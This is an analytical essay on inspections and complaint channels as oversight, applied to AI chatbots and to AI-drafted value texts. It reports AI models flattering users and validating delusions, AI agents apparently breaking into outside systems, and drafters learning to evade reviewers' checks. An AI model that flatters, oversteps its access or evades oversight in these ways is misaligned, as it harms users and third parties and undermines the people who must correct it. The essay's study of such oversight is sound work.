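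Inspectors can also come to serve the people they inspect, which economists call capture. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more honestly, and their factories polluted less. Inspectors therefore need oversight too, and random checks seem to work on them as well as on factories.

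Olken's results came from a single round of government audits, and he warns that villages could learn to bribe auditors who keep coming back. He suggests rotating the auditors, or auditing less often and punishing more.

Inspectors also tend to find problems that show up in paperwork. The Indonesian auditors reported a problem in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but most of the problems were procedural. Half of the villages hadn't kept the daily ledger properly, and 38 percent hadn't followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Auditors rarely had proof that would support a prosecution, which may be why nearly a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain of an audit. Villages with worse administrative scores also had more money missing, but good records don't rule out theft.

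Delegates may also shift their misconduct to areas that aren't inspected. The auditors checked accounts and roads but not whom the project hired. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. About 30 percent of all households had such work. Favouritism is the more likely explanation, though Olken doesn't consider it proven. Honest officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but Olken found no similar increase for other well-connected villagers.

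Finally, an inspector needs a standard to inspect against. McCubbins and Schwartz made this point about vague laws, but a precise standard can also be wrong. A laboratory can test whether a loaf contains less than 20 parts per million of gluten, but testing loaves won't show whether 20 is the right limit. An inspector who checked only whether the Robodebt computer had followed its instructions would have approved nearly every debt, because it averaged people's incomes as its designers intended, while one who compared the debts with the law would have rejected them. A complaint can be about the rule itself, as when a loaf within the legal limit makes somebody ill.

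### Using each method to check the other

Most overseers use both methods, as Congress does, and some combinations work better than either method alone. The simplest is to send inspectors where people have complained. In 2012 Levine told Congress that about half of the roughly 100,000 workplace inspections in the United States each year were responses to complaints or accidents. An inspector can verify a complaint, and she doesn't have to search at random. But inspectors sent this way reach only the places where somebody dared to complain.

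An overseer can estimate how many bad decisions complaints miss by also inspecting a random sample of decisions that nobody complained about. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions, and complaints lead inspectors to 60 bad ones. The inspectors then check 300 of the remaining decisions at random and find six bad ones, or 2 percent. That suggests about 200 more bad decisions that nobody reported, so complaints caught fewer than a quarter of the total. With only six cases, the true number of unreported bad decisions could be anywhere from about 70 to 430, but the overseer now knows that a lack of complaints doesn't mean the decisions were sound.

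A random sample large enough to split by group can also show which groups complain too little. Suppose two districts have equal rates of bad decisions in the sample, but one sends in five times as many complaints per decision. People in the other district are probably reporting fewer of the bad decisions, and the overseer could put an advocate there or make it easier to complain.

Random checks are easy to cut because they look unproductive. If inspectors confirm one complaint in three and find one bad decision in every 50 random checks, a visit prompted by a complaint seems about 17 times as useful. An inspectorate that has to report how many violations it found will be tempted to drop the random visits, and then it can't learn which bad decisions nobody complains about.

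Random checks can also miss whatever the records they check leave out. OSHA chose its targets using injury figures that employers reported. It audited a random sample of these reports against the employers' injury logs and fined those who had misreported. Johnson and colleagues say these audits found little misreporting. But an injury that a worker never mentioned to his boss appears in neither the report nor the log, so comparing the two can't detect it. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a blog post from the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, argues that choosing targets by injury rate alone misses many dangerous firms, including those that report inaccurately and those whose hazards haven't hurt anyone badly yet. Choosing targets this way also sends inspectors to many firms that turn out to be obeying the rules.

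Inspection can also help the public hold a delegate to account. The Indonesian auditors read their findings aloud at open village meetings, where they could embarrass officials who had little to fear from the courts. Olken estimates that the audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years, and that missing spending there fell to about 6 percent. He didn't assign the election dates, so those villages may have differed in other ways. But it makes sense that an official would worry more about an audit if the people who hear the results can soon vote him out.

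## Complaints about AI systems already in use

A company that releases a chatbot is in much the same position as Congress with an agency. It has delegated decisions about how to answer each user, and it can check them by reading conversations or by waiting for users to object. Governments have the same choice when they oversee the company. By late 2026, companies and governments had set up ways for people to complain, such as a button beside each answer and a formal complaint under European law.

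### Complaining with a button

The easiest way to complain about a chatbot is to click the thumbs-down button, which both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have. The company doesn't have to reply. But a rating can change the delegate more directly than a letter to a member of Congress can, because developers may use ratings to train later versions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them on criteria such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. It then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Before a release, OpenAI also runs *A/B tests*, giving a candidate version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use it.

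Ratings include praise, like the message "better" in Lupia and McCubbins's model, but users often know less than the complainant in that model. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to an answer about chest pain knows it was clear and kind, but may not know whether it was right.

### The flattering update of April 2025

In spring 2025 OpenAI was choosing between several new versions of GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that one version, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. Its results on OpenAI's other behaviour tests were also generally good, but none of the tests required for a release measured *sycophancy*,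 the tendency to flatter or agree with users whatever the merits of what they say. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The doubts came from people who had spent time talking to HH. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too full of praise. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a somewhat different account. It says some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly raised sycophancy in the hands-on tests. In both accounts, OpenAI went with users' favourable verdict over the unfavourable one from a few of its own staff.

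The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users objected at once, and many posted screenshots on Reddit and X. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes one where ChatGPT called a crude joke product a work of genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In another, it praised the clear thinking of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, warned about training models to please people, and Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, shared similar concerns.

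By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, whereas Robodebt's victims waited nearly three years. Users could see the harm in a single answer, and anyone could check a complaint by asking a similar question. OpenAI still had the old version and needed nobody's permission to restore it. The complaints were also public and embarrassing, which mattered a great deal in the Chinese pollution experiment.

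The complaints led OpenAI to withdraw only the worst version, however. OpenAI went back to a version from March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The company kept the March version because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, thought people had noticed the April update only because GPT-4o flattered them so clumsily. He expected future systems to be subtler.

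An earlier warning had come from delighted users. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. A count of complaints would have missed these emails. The company's own inspectors were looking for other problems, such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, and didn't search conversations for signs of distress.

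The journalists eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered people less, and its safety staff then analysed a statistical sample of conversations. They found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, which would be about 560,000 people. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the sample included people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, while the journalists were looking for crises connected to it. But only the sample let OpenAI estimate how many users might be at risk.

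GPT-5 brought new complaints from users who found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and customers can now choose its personality. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had heard loud complaints in April that ChatGPT was too flattering, and others after August that it wasn't warm enough. Both groups may have described their own experience accurately, but the company couldn't learn which version was better for people by counting their complaints.

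### When users like what harms them

HH's popularity in the A/B tests could have been a quirk of one model, so experiments are useful. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models take the user's side. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's voters had judged that every writer was in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 percent of cases.

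They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves on the wrong side of one of these disputes and read an AI's answer that either flattered them or agreed with the voters. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI set up either to flatter about as much as commercial models do or not to flatter.

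| | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62 percent higher | 25 percent higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | 28 percent lower | 10 percent lower |
| Rated quality of the AI's answers | 9 percent higher | 9 percent higher |

Each figure compares people who got flattery with people who didn't. Those who got it also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

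The effects on judgement were smaller when people talked about their own lives, which is closer to ordinary use. The researchers measured what people intended right after one conversation and didn't follow them to see who apologised. They also couldn't know who was at fault in the real disputes, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Even so, people preferred the version that made them less willing to make peace, and a company that relied on their ratings would have chosen it.

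Their ratings also leave out the other person in the quarrel. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he owes his sister an apology, it tells him he doesn't, and he gives the answer a thumbs-up. His sister never saw the conversation, so she can't rate it, and she is unlikely to blame a chatbot for his silence. Like the clients of Prendergast's officials, users report the mistakes that hurt them. Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

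In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers and their co-authors (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) looked for harms of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using a tool designed to protect users' privacy. This is police-patrol oversight, because it covers conversations that nobody complained about. They looked for conversations that could *disempower* someone by leaving her with false beliefs about the world, replacing her own moral judgement with the AI's, or leading her to act against her own values.

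Sharma and colleagues define their terms with the example of a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't really believe they matter more, or draft a public comment for her that fails to express her view. An agency or legislator who received that comment would hear a complaint she doesn't have.

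Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher when people talked about relationships or how to live. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and advised users when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged. Some users came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

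Among the conversations that users had rated, those the researchers flagged as having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment, and it fits Cheng and colleagues' results. The evidence is weaker than theirs in that the ratings come from people who chose to give one, and the researchers mostly measured a risk of harm because a transcript rarely shows what happened next. But it is stronger in that these were ordinary users with real problems. Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings might partly reflect a genuine wish to let somebody else decide, which isn't always bad for people.

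They also found that the share of flagged conversations among those with user feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They don't know why. The mix of people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

Users who later realize that an answer harmed them may still be outvoted. Suppose 100 people compare a flattering answer with a frank one, and 60 prefer the flattering one. One of the 60 then loses a friend because of it. Even if she could change her vote, the flattering answer would win 59 to 41, because ratings measure how many people liked an answer, not how much any of them lost.

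OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the withdrawal, blamed the update on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking people again after a month would catch some regrets, but not the harm to the sister or to a user who still believes what the chatbot told him. OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as sycophancy as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. That policy would have given its tone team's doubts more weight in April.

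### Complaining to a regulator in Europe

In the European Union, a user who is dissatisfied with the company's response can turn to the government. Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products on sale. The authority must take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures, according to the copy of the text in *Article 85*, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These duties don't guarantee that the authority will investigate each complaint or put right what happened to the person who made it.

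A complainant must first find the right office. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the European Commission's AI Office handles systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so a complaint about it should go to the AI Office. A patient complaining about a hospital chatbot that a small firm built on one of those models would normally go to a national authority. She would have to know who made the model, although the Office may pass on a misdirected complaint if she agrees.

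People can complain to the AI Office through three channels. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* describes a form for the general public. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out a separate route for companies that build on somebody else's model, and its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* introduces a third for insiders.

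| Channel | Who may use it | Anonymous? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| General complaints | Any person or organisation | No | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside the Office's remit |
| Downstream complaints | Companies whose AI systems use another company's general-purpose model | No | The same, after the Commission examines the information |
| Whistleblower reports | People with a professional connection to the developer, such as employees and contractors | Yes, if they wish | Confirmation in 7 working days, a decision on remit in 14, and feedback within 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |

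Members of the public can't use the general form to report suspected breaches of the rules for general-purpose models themselves, such as the duty of the most advanced developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A company that builds on such a model can use the downstream channel, but it may have good reason not to. According to PPC Land, the company must give its name, and the developer may see the file when it defends itself. A small firm could depend on the developer for a model it can't replace, much as a worker who reports a safety hazard depends on her employer.

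Every complaint also has to allege a breach of the Act, and a chatbot can harm people without breaching it. The Act bans some kinds of manipulation, but probably not ordinary flattery. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those that employers use to screen job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, an applicant may have a right to complain about such a system but few rules on which to base the complaint.

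The Commission's descriptions of the three channels include no figures on how many people have used them or what happened as a result, so outsiders can't tell whether few people complain or many complain and nothing happens. The channels are new, and the Act became generally applicable only in August 2026.

### Insiders

Insiders often know about a problem before the public does, as OpenAI's tone team did. The AI Office opened its whistleblower channel in November 2025. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, had advised on drafting the channel's policies. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes an invitation to report any activity that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, as well as breaches of the Act. A member of a team like OpenAI's could therefore report worries about a flattering chatbot without being sure that it broke a rule.

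According to AIWI, three dedicated staff receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with anyone else. To get legal protection from reprisals, a whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe the report was true, so people who are honest but unsure have less reason to keep quiet.

According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), EU whistleblower law didn't automatically cover reports about breaches of the AI Act until 2 August 2026. For the channel's first eight months, insiders had to rely mainly on the Office keeping their identity secret. People outside the EU can use the channel too, but an engineer in California doesn't get the EU's protection from reprisals. AIWI notes that American law on misleading shareholders may protect some US insiders. It also says the Office still has to prove that it can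 enforce the Act.

California, where many leading AI companies are based, has its own law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company and send monthly updates to whoever made the report.

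California's law covers fewer people and fewer problems than the European channel. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover someone who works on a chatbot's tone. The danger they report must also come from a *catastrophic risk*, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. A chatbot that harms thousands of people one at a time doesn't fit that definition. The first official figures on reports are due in 2027, when the attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries. AIWI mentions a proposed federal law to protect AI whistleblowers, which would help employees in states without a similar law.

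### Public lists of incidents

People can also report AI harms to public lists. One of the largest is the AI Incident Database, which was inspired by the records that help airlines learn from crashes. Anyone can submit an incident through a web form, usually by sending a news story, and editors decide whether to include it. Unlike an aviation regulator, the database has no investigators, and nobody has to respond to an entry.

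*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. In 2023 the editors began tagging official responses from the companies responsible, hoping to learn what had gone wrong. They had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, but the researchers found that 97 percent were not official responses. Some were reactions from victims or politicians, and others were remarks a company had made when a journalist or regulator asked. Only five were proactive statements by a developer or by the organisation using the system, and the researchers thought even these revealed almost nothing about what the companies had learned.

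Incidents didn't seem more likely to get a response when it was clear whom to blame. The same organisation had both built and used the system in almost 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of incidents with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. After someone circulated fake sexual images of girls at a New Jersey high school, parents organised, the police investigated and the story spread as far as Britain, although no developer was known.

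Because most of the tagged reports came from people other than the companies, these percentages measure public outrage better than they measure which companies answer for their mistakes. Richards and colleagues also offer tentative evidence that organisations get better responses than individuals do. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but when it harmed another organisation years later, it began an official investigation within a month. That comparison rests on two incidents, and Microsoft may have become more careful in between.

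The database also contains only harms reported in the news, almost always in English. Journalists prefer surprising events, such as a security robot knocking over a toddler. If a chatbot made a million people slightly less willing to apologise, journalists would have no single event to report. Richards and colleagues warn that harms nobody has yet described clearly are likely to be missing.

### Who noticed two intrusions in 2026

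AI systems that act by themselves can harm organisations that never chose to use them. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried out the intrusion, according to its technical report published that August.

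Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first, within about five days of its start. It is a technology company with strong reasons to watch its own systems, so it is better equipped to complain than most. But it could report only that somebody had broken in. OpenAI took another four days to connect the intrusion to its own agents.

In June 2026 there was also unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, through OpenAI. No alarm from a patient, an official or the portal's own monitoring had reached the government first. A complaint system could not have helped, because the people with a reason to complain did not know anything had happened.

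Two incidents can't show how often victims notice, and a company's willingness to report on itself may depend on press attention. By September OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face. Both incidents also involved the conduct of AI systems rather than a written set of values. Breaking into a computer system is illegal, so once there was evidence, nobody had to argue about whether it was wrong. A badly chosen sentence in a set of principles may break no law and leave no trace in a security log, which makes it harder to notice than either intrusion.

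## Whether complaints could keep AI-drafted values in check

AI systems now help write the principles that govern AI systems. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people still do most of the writing, but models supply some of the wording and criticism.

### How much AI systems write today

Anthropic published its current principles for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. According to the fuller acknowledgements in the web version, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, while Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text for the human authors. The acknowledgements don't identify those passages. Anthropic also asks its current models to criticise the document, and wants to know if Claude disagrees with any of it after reflection. Claude models have therefore both helped draft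 the principles and been asked for complaints about them.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on which reasonable people might differ and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI system then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. For the biggest disagreements, a model proposed new wording for the Model Spec, tested it with the ranking system, and kept the changes that brought the system's rankings closer to the participants'.

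A researcher also wrote proposals after reading the participants' reasons. This slower method showed that people cared about indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Staff then revised the proposals by hand, and internal reviewers adopted some and set others aside. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants. It also worries that such a heavily automated process may lack legitimacy because people find the automated parts harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text to the Spec, and staff from a range of departments approve the final updates.

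The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, is an AI system that writes the whole text of a group's statement. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model writes several possible group statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the one with the most predicted support. The members criticise it, and the system writes a revision. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The statements were about public policy, but a company could use the same method to write statements about an AI's conduct.

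Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, draws on police patrols and fire alarms to analyse governments that use AI in administrative decisions, and Wuttke and colleagues apply the theory of delegation to the same subject. Both study AI that carries out policy, not AI that drafts values for people to adopt. Lupia and McCubbins did not test their four conditions on drafted values, so applying them here is an inference from their model. The worked examples below are made up.

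### What a panel can learn before it votes

In the earlier example, a panel votes on a medical chatbot's principles, which range from full detail (0) to pure reassurance (1). The panel wants 0.2, and the old text is at 0.7. The draft appears to be at 0.5 but would be at 0.9 in practice, further from what the panel wants than the old text, so the panel should reject it. Three informants could warn the panel: the AI that wrote the draft, people who comment on it, and a second AI assigned to criticise it.

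It is hard to penalise an AI drafter for lying, because it has no job to lose. The nearest equivalent is for the developer to give misleading explanations low scores in training, but this works only where reviewers spot the problem. Training against the falsehoods that reviewers catch could even make the drafter more likely to produce ones they can't. A penalty also doesn't correct ignorance, and the drafter may not know how many users sound frightened.

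Human critics differ in how much they risk by exaggerating. An employee who exaggerates a fault may lose her colleagues' trust, and that risk makes her complaints more believable, though she may also keep quiet about a real fault if her manager likes the draft. A member of the public who comments risks almost nothing by exaggerating.

The panel can learn even less from an informant's willingness to spend time or money when the informant is an AI system. An AI can produce a new draft for pennies, so the panel can't assume that a new draft makes more than a tiny change. A second AI can object to every sentence for just as little money, and the panel would soon give its objections as little attention as a higher court gives a judge who always dissents. The company could fix this by limiting the critic to three objections per draft. The panel would then learn which faults the critic ranks highest,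 but it wouldn't hear about the fourth. A comment that took a human critic an evening to write used to show that she cared, but a language model can now write it in a minute.

Whether the informants share the panel's preferences is the hardest condition to judge. Lupia and McCubbins advise legislators to look for complainants who share their preferences, but warn that this is risky for anyone who can't perceive the complainants' preferences accurately. Nobody can yet determine an AI's preferences from its design. If a company trains a model on one set of principles and then asks it to comment on the next set, the model will probably judge the new set partly by the old one, so its approval of a draft may reflect its training.

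A second AI doesn't help much as a critic if it is too similar to the first. Suppose a draft contains 100 flaws that the drafter failed to notice. A critic with different blind spots that misses 30 percent of flaws would leave 30 of them, while a copy of the drafter might leave nearly all 100. The critic may also hold back objections. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that AI systems may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request because they have been trained to please people and follow instructions. They argue that developers need to build in some friction so that a system can recognise when a request is ambiguous enough to question.

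A critic with a known bias could do better than one that tries to be neutral, for the reason Bawn gave about interest groups. Suppose the company tells the second AI to argue for patients who want every detail, with an ideal of 0. Both this advocate and the panel, whose ideal is 0.2, prefer any draft below 0.7 to the old text. So when the advocate calls a draft worse than the old text, the panel can believe it. The advocate would object to the draft at 0.9, and the panel would be right to vote no. This works only if the advocate can tell that the draft means 0.9 in practice and argues as instructed. A real patients' group with the same known bias would work as well if it had the time.

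The panel can verify some claims about the draft itself. It could compare the chatbot's answers to 300 real medical questions under the old text and the new one. If reassurance pushes out useful detail in 240 of them, the panel has learned that the draft means something like 0.9. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks whose results are easy to check, such as a mathematical proof, from those that require either a trusted delegate or laborious oversight. A value text involves both, because tests can show how a clause changes the answers, but the panel must still judge whether a frightened person is better off with them.

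The choice of test questions also matters, because a drafter that picked its own examples could pick easy ones. OpenAI's staff chose the prompts in their experiment, and they note that the ranking system's reading of the Spec can change with the model used. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples in a recent update have answers that several considerations already settle, so they don't show anyone what to do in hard cases. A panel that read only examples like these could approve a clause without learning much about it.

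A company can also test the critic by planting flaws. Suppose it puts 50 flawed clauses among 150 sound ones, and the critic flags 40 of the flawed clauses and 15 of the sound ones. About 73 percent of its warnings are right. In a real draft with ten flawed clauses out of 200, the same critic would flag eight flawed clauses and 19 sound ones, so only about 30 percent of its warnings would be right. The panel would do well to read all 27 flagged clauses, which is much less work than reading 200. But the test covers only the kinds of flaw that the company thought to plant.

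Verification therefore looks the most useful of the four conditions for the panel, because it doesn't depend on the drafter's motives and can catch honest mistakes as well as lies.

### One clause after the vote

Suppose a panel has adopted an AI's draft of the values for a general assistant with ten million users, and one clause is "respect the user's stated wishes". People would understandably vote for it.

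OpenAI gives a more careful version of the idea a central place in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises the Spec around five values, including "faithfulness to human intent". According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, this means understanding what people intend and value rather than following instructions literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the Spec. A model helping someone compare job offers may take account of priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. The made-up clause has no such safeguard, but the harms below could arise in milder form under a better clause.

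Complaints can miss a harm that is spread across many users. Suppose two million people tell the assistant to keep its answers short, and it often leaves out a cheaper phone contract or a refund they could claim, which costs each of them about $5 a year. Few would complain, because people rarely notice something missing from an answer. A user who did find out would probably blame himself for asking for short answers, and wouldn't spend an hour complaining over $5. If one in 100,000 complained anyway, the company would get 20 complaints about a total loss of $10 million a year. Those 20 could easily get lost among thousands of others unless someone was already looking for the problem.

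A trainee bookkeeper tells the assistant to fill in the accounts and never explain them. Five years later she applies for a senior job and can't find the error in a balance sheet. She notices the harm but can't trace it to its cause, so the fire alarm fails. She could blame her employer, her course or her own laziness, and each may deserve some of the blame.

Even if she traced the harm to the clause, the text would have changed by then. OpenAI's October Spec came 72 days after the previous version, dated 18 August 2026. At that pace, her complaint would concern a text about 25 versions old. If the clause had survived, the company could remove it, but that might not undo its effects. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that a published constitution, and all the talk about it, spread through the data used to train later models. Future versions of Claude and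 models from other companies will know about the old text.

The assistant can harm someone who doesn't use it. Suppose a landlord asks it for a letter demanding $400 for a worn carpet, and tells it not to mention that the tenant can dispute the charge. The tenant pays. He knows he has lost $400 and may suspect he didn't owe it, but he blames the landlord, who deserves most of the blame. He doesn't know an AI wrote the letter, and he has no conversation to rate. If he wins at a tribunal, he gets his money back, but the clause in the assistant's values stays as it is.

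OpenAI's new Spec gives people like the tenant some protection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec defines care partly as paying attention to the circumstances of those affected, and that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. But according to Infobae, controlling and communicating side effects is now a "user-level" principle, which OpenAI explained in March is a kind that users can override with explicit instructions. So a user could probably set aside some of this protection, though not the firmer safety rules that rank above it.

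The complaints that do arrive would push the clause toward even more obedience, because users know at once when the assistant overrides their wishes. Suppose it wrongly overrides 1,000 users and wrongly obeys another 1,000, harming one outsider each time. If 5 percent of the overridden users and 0.1 percent of the harmed outsiders complain, the company receives 50 complaints that the assistant is too stubborn and one that it is too obedient. Prendergast's officials faced the same kind of bias.

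### Vague principles and clear rules

When a complaint does reach the company, somebody has to decide whether the assistant broke the clause. "Respect" could mean obeying the landlord or warning him that the tenant has rights. Anthropic recognises that clear rules make violations easier to identify, but generally prefers to cultivate good judgement because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. The legal scholar Yuval Shany also reads Claude's constitution as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Under a broad standard, a company can answer almost any complaint by replying that the model weighed the considerations and reached a different conclusion.

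Clear rules also have a drawback, which Peterson describes using a model of a government that uses AI in its administration. The government first sets up safeguards, then decides how widely to use AI and how far to standardise the checks on it. A new leader later inherits the system and, with some probability, wants to abuse it. Standardised checks let outsiders prove a violation, which makes complaining easier. But their results are also predictable, so an insider can study which actions pass and which raise a flag until he finds a harmful action that passes. In the model, once the checks have deterred blatant abuses, making decisions easier to audit and more standardised can raise the overall risk.

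A value text could have the same problem. If the clause became "never omit a legal right from a letter", the tenant's complaint would be easy to prove, but a landlord would soon learn to ask for a letter that mentions the right in a footnote. This applies Peterson's logic to a different case, and ordinary users can't experiment as freely as officials who run the system. Because a complaint that nobody can verify is of little use, I think clear rules are still worth having where a harm is easy to define.

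### When the AI shapes what people complain about

People complain when they get less than they think they are owed, and an assistant that millions of people consult can affect what they think they are owed. Suppose the bookkeeper feels uneasy and asks the assistant whether it has served her well. It applies the same principle and answers that it did what she asked. She finds this reasonable, so she sees no reason to complain.

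This would make complaints less likely without reducing any harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 victims, half of whom traced the harm to its cause, a complaint was almost certain. If nine in ten of those who trace it judge it by the assistant's standard and see nothing wrong, the chance of a complaint falls to 39 percent. If no one complains, the company can't tell whether people are content because the assistant treats them well or because it shaped their idea of good treatment.

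There is some evidence that AI models carry their makers' priorities into other people's decisions. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama before and after the training that gives a model its values. He gave them 20 business dilemmas with two options each and checked whether legitimate changes in the circumstances would reverse a model's recommendation. The values training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation, and the commercial models were about as rigid or more so. In a second task, the training also changed which groups, such as customers or shareholders, the model favoured.

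Park shows mathematically why a firm can't always fix this with better instructions. He calculates how far a model's behaviour must move to reach an even split between two options, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. The distance is 0.51 for a model that recommends one option 90 percent of the time, 1.61 at 99 percent and 2.76 at 99.9 percent. A firm whose supplier allows a movement of only 1 can reverse the first recommendation but not the others. Park concludes that without such tests an organisation can't tell whether it is exercising its own judgement or inheriting the supplier's. His experiments measured what models recommend, not whether managers came to agree with them, so they support only half of the worry about standards.

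After using the Habermas Machine, members of a group held more similar views than before, which didn't happen when people only exchanged opinions. Tessler and colleagues treat this as a success, and it may be one, since people often learn something from a fair summary of what others think. But it means people who approve an AI's text may no longer hold quite the views they started with.

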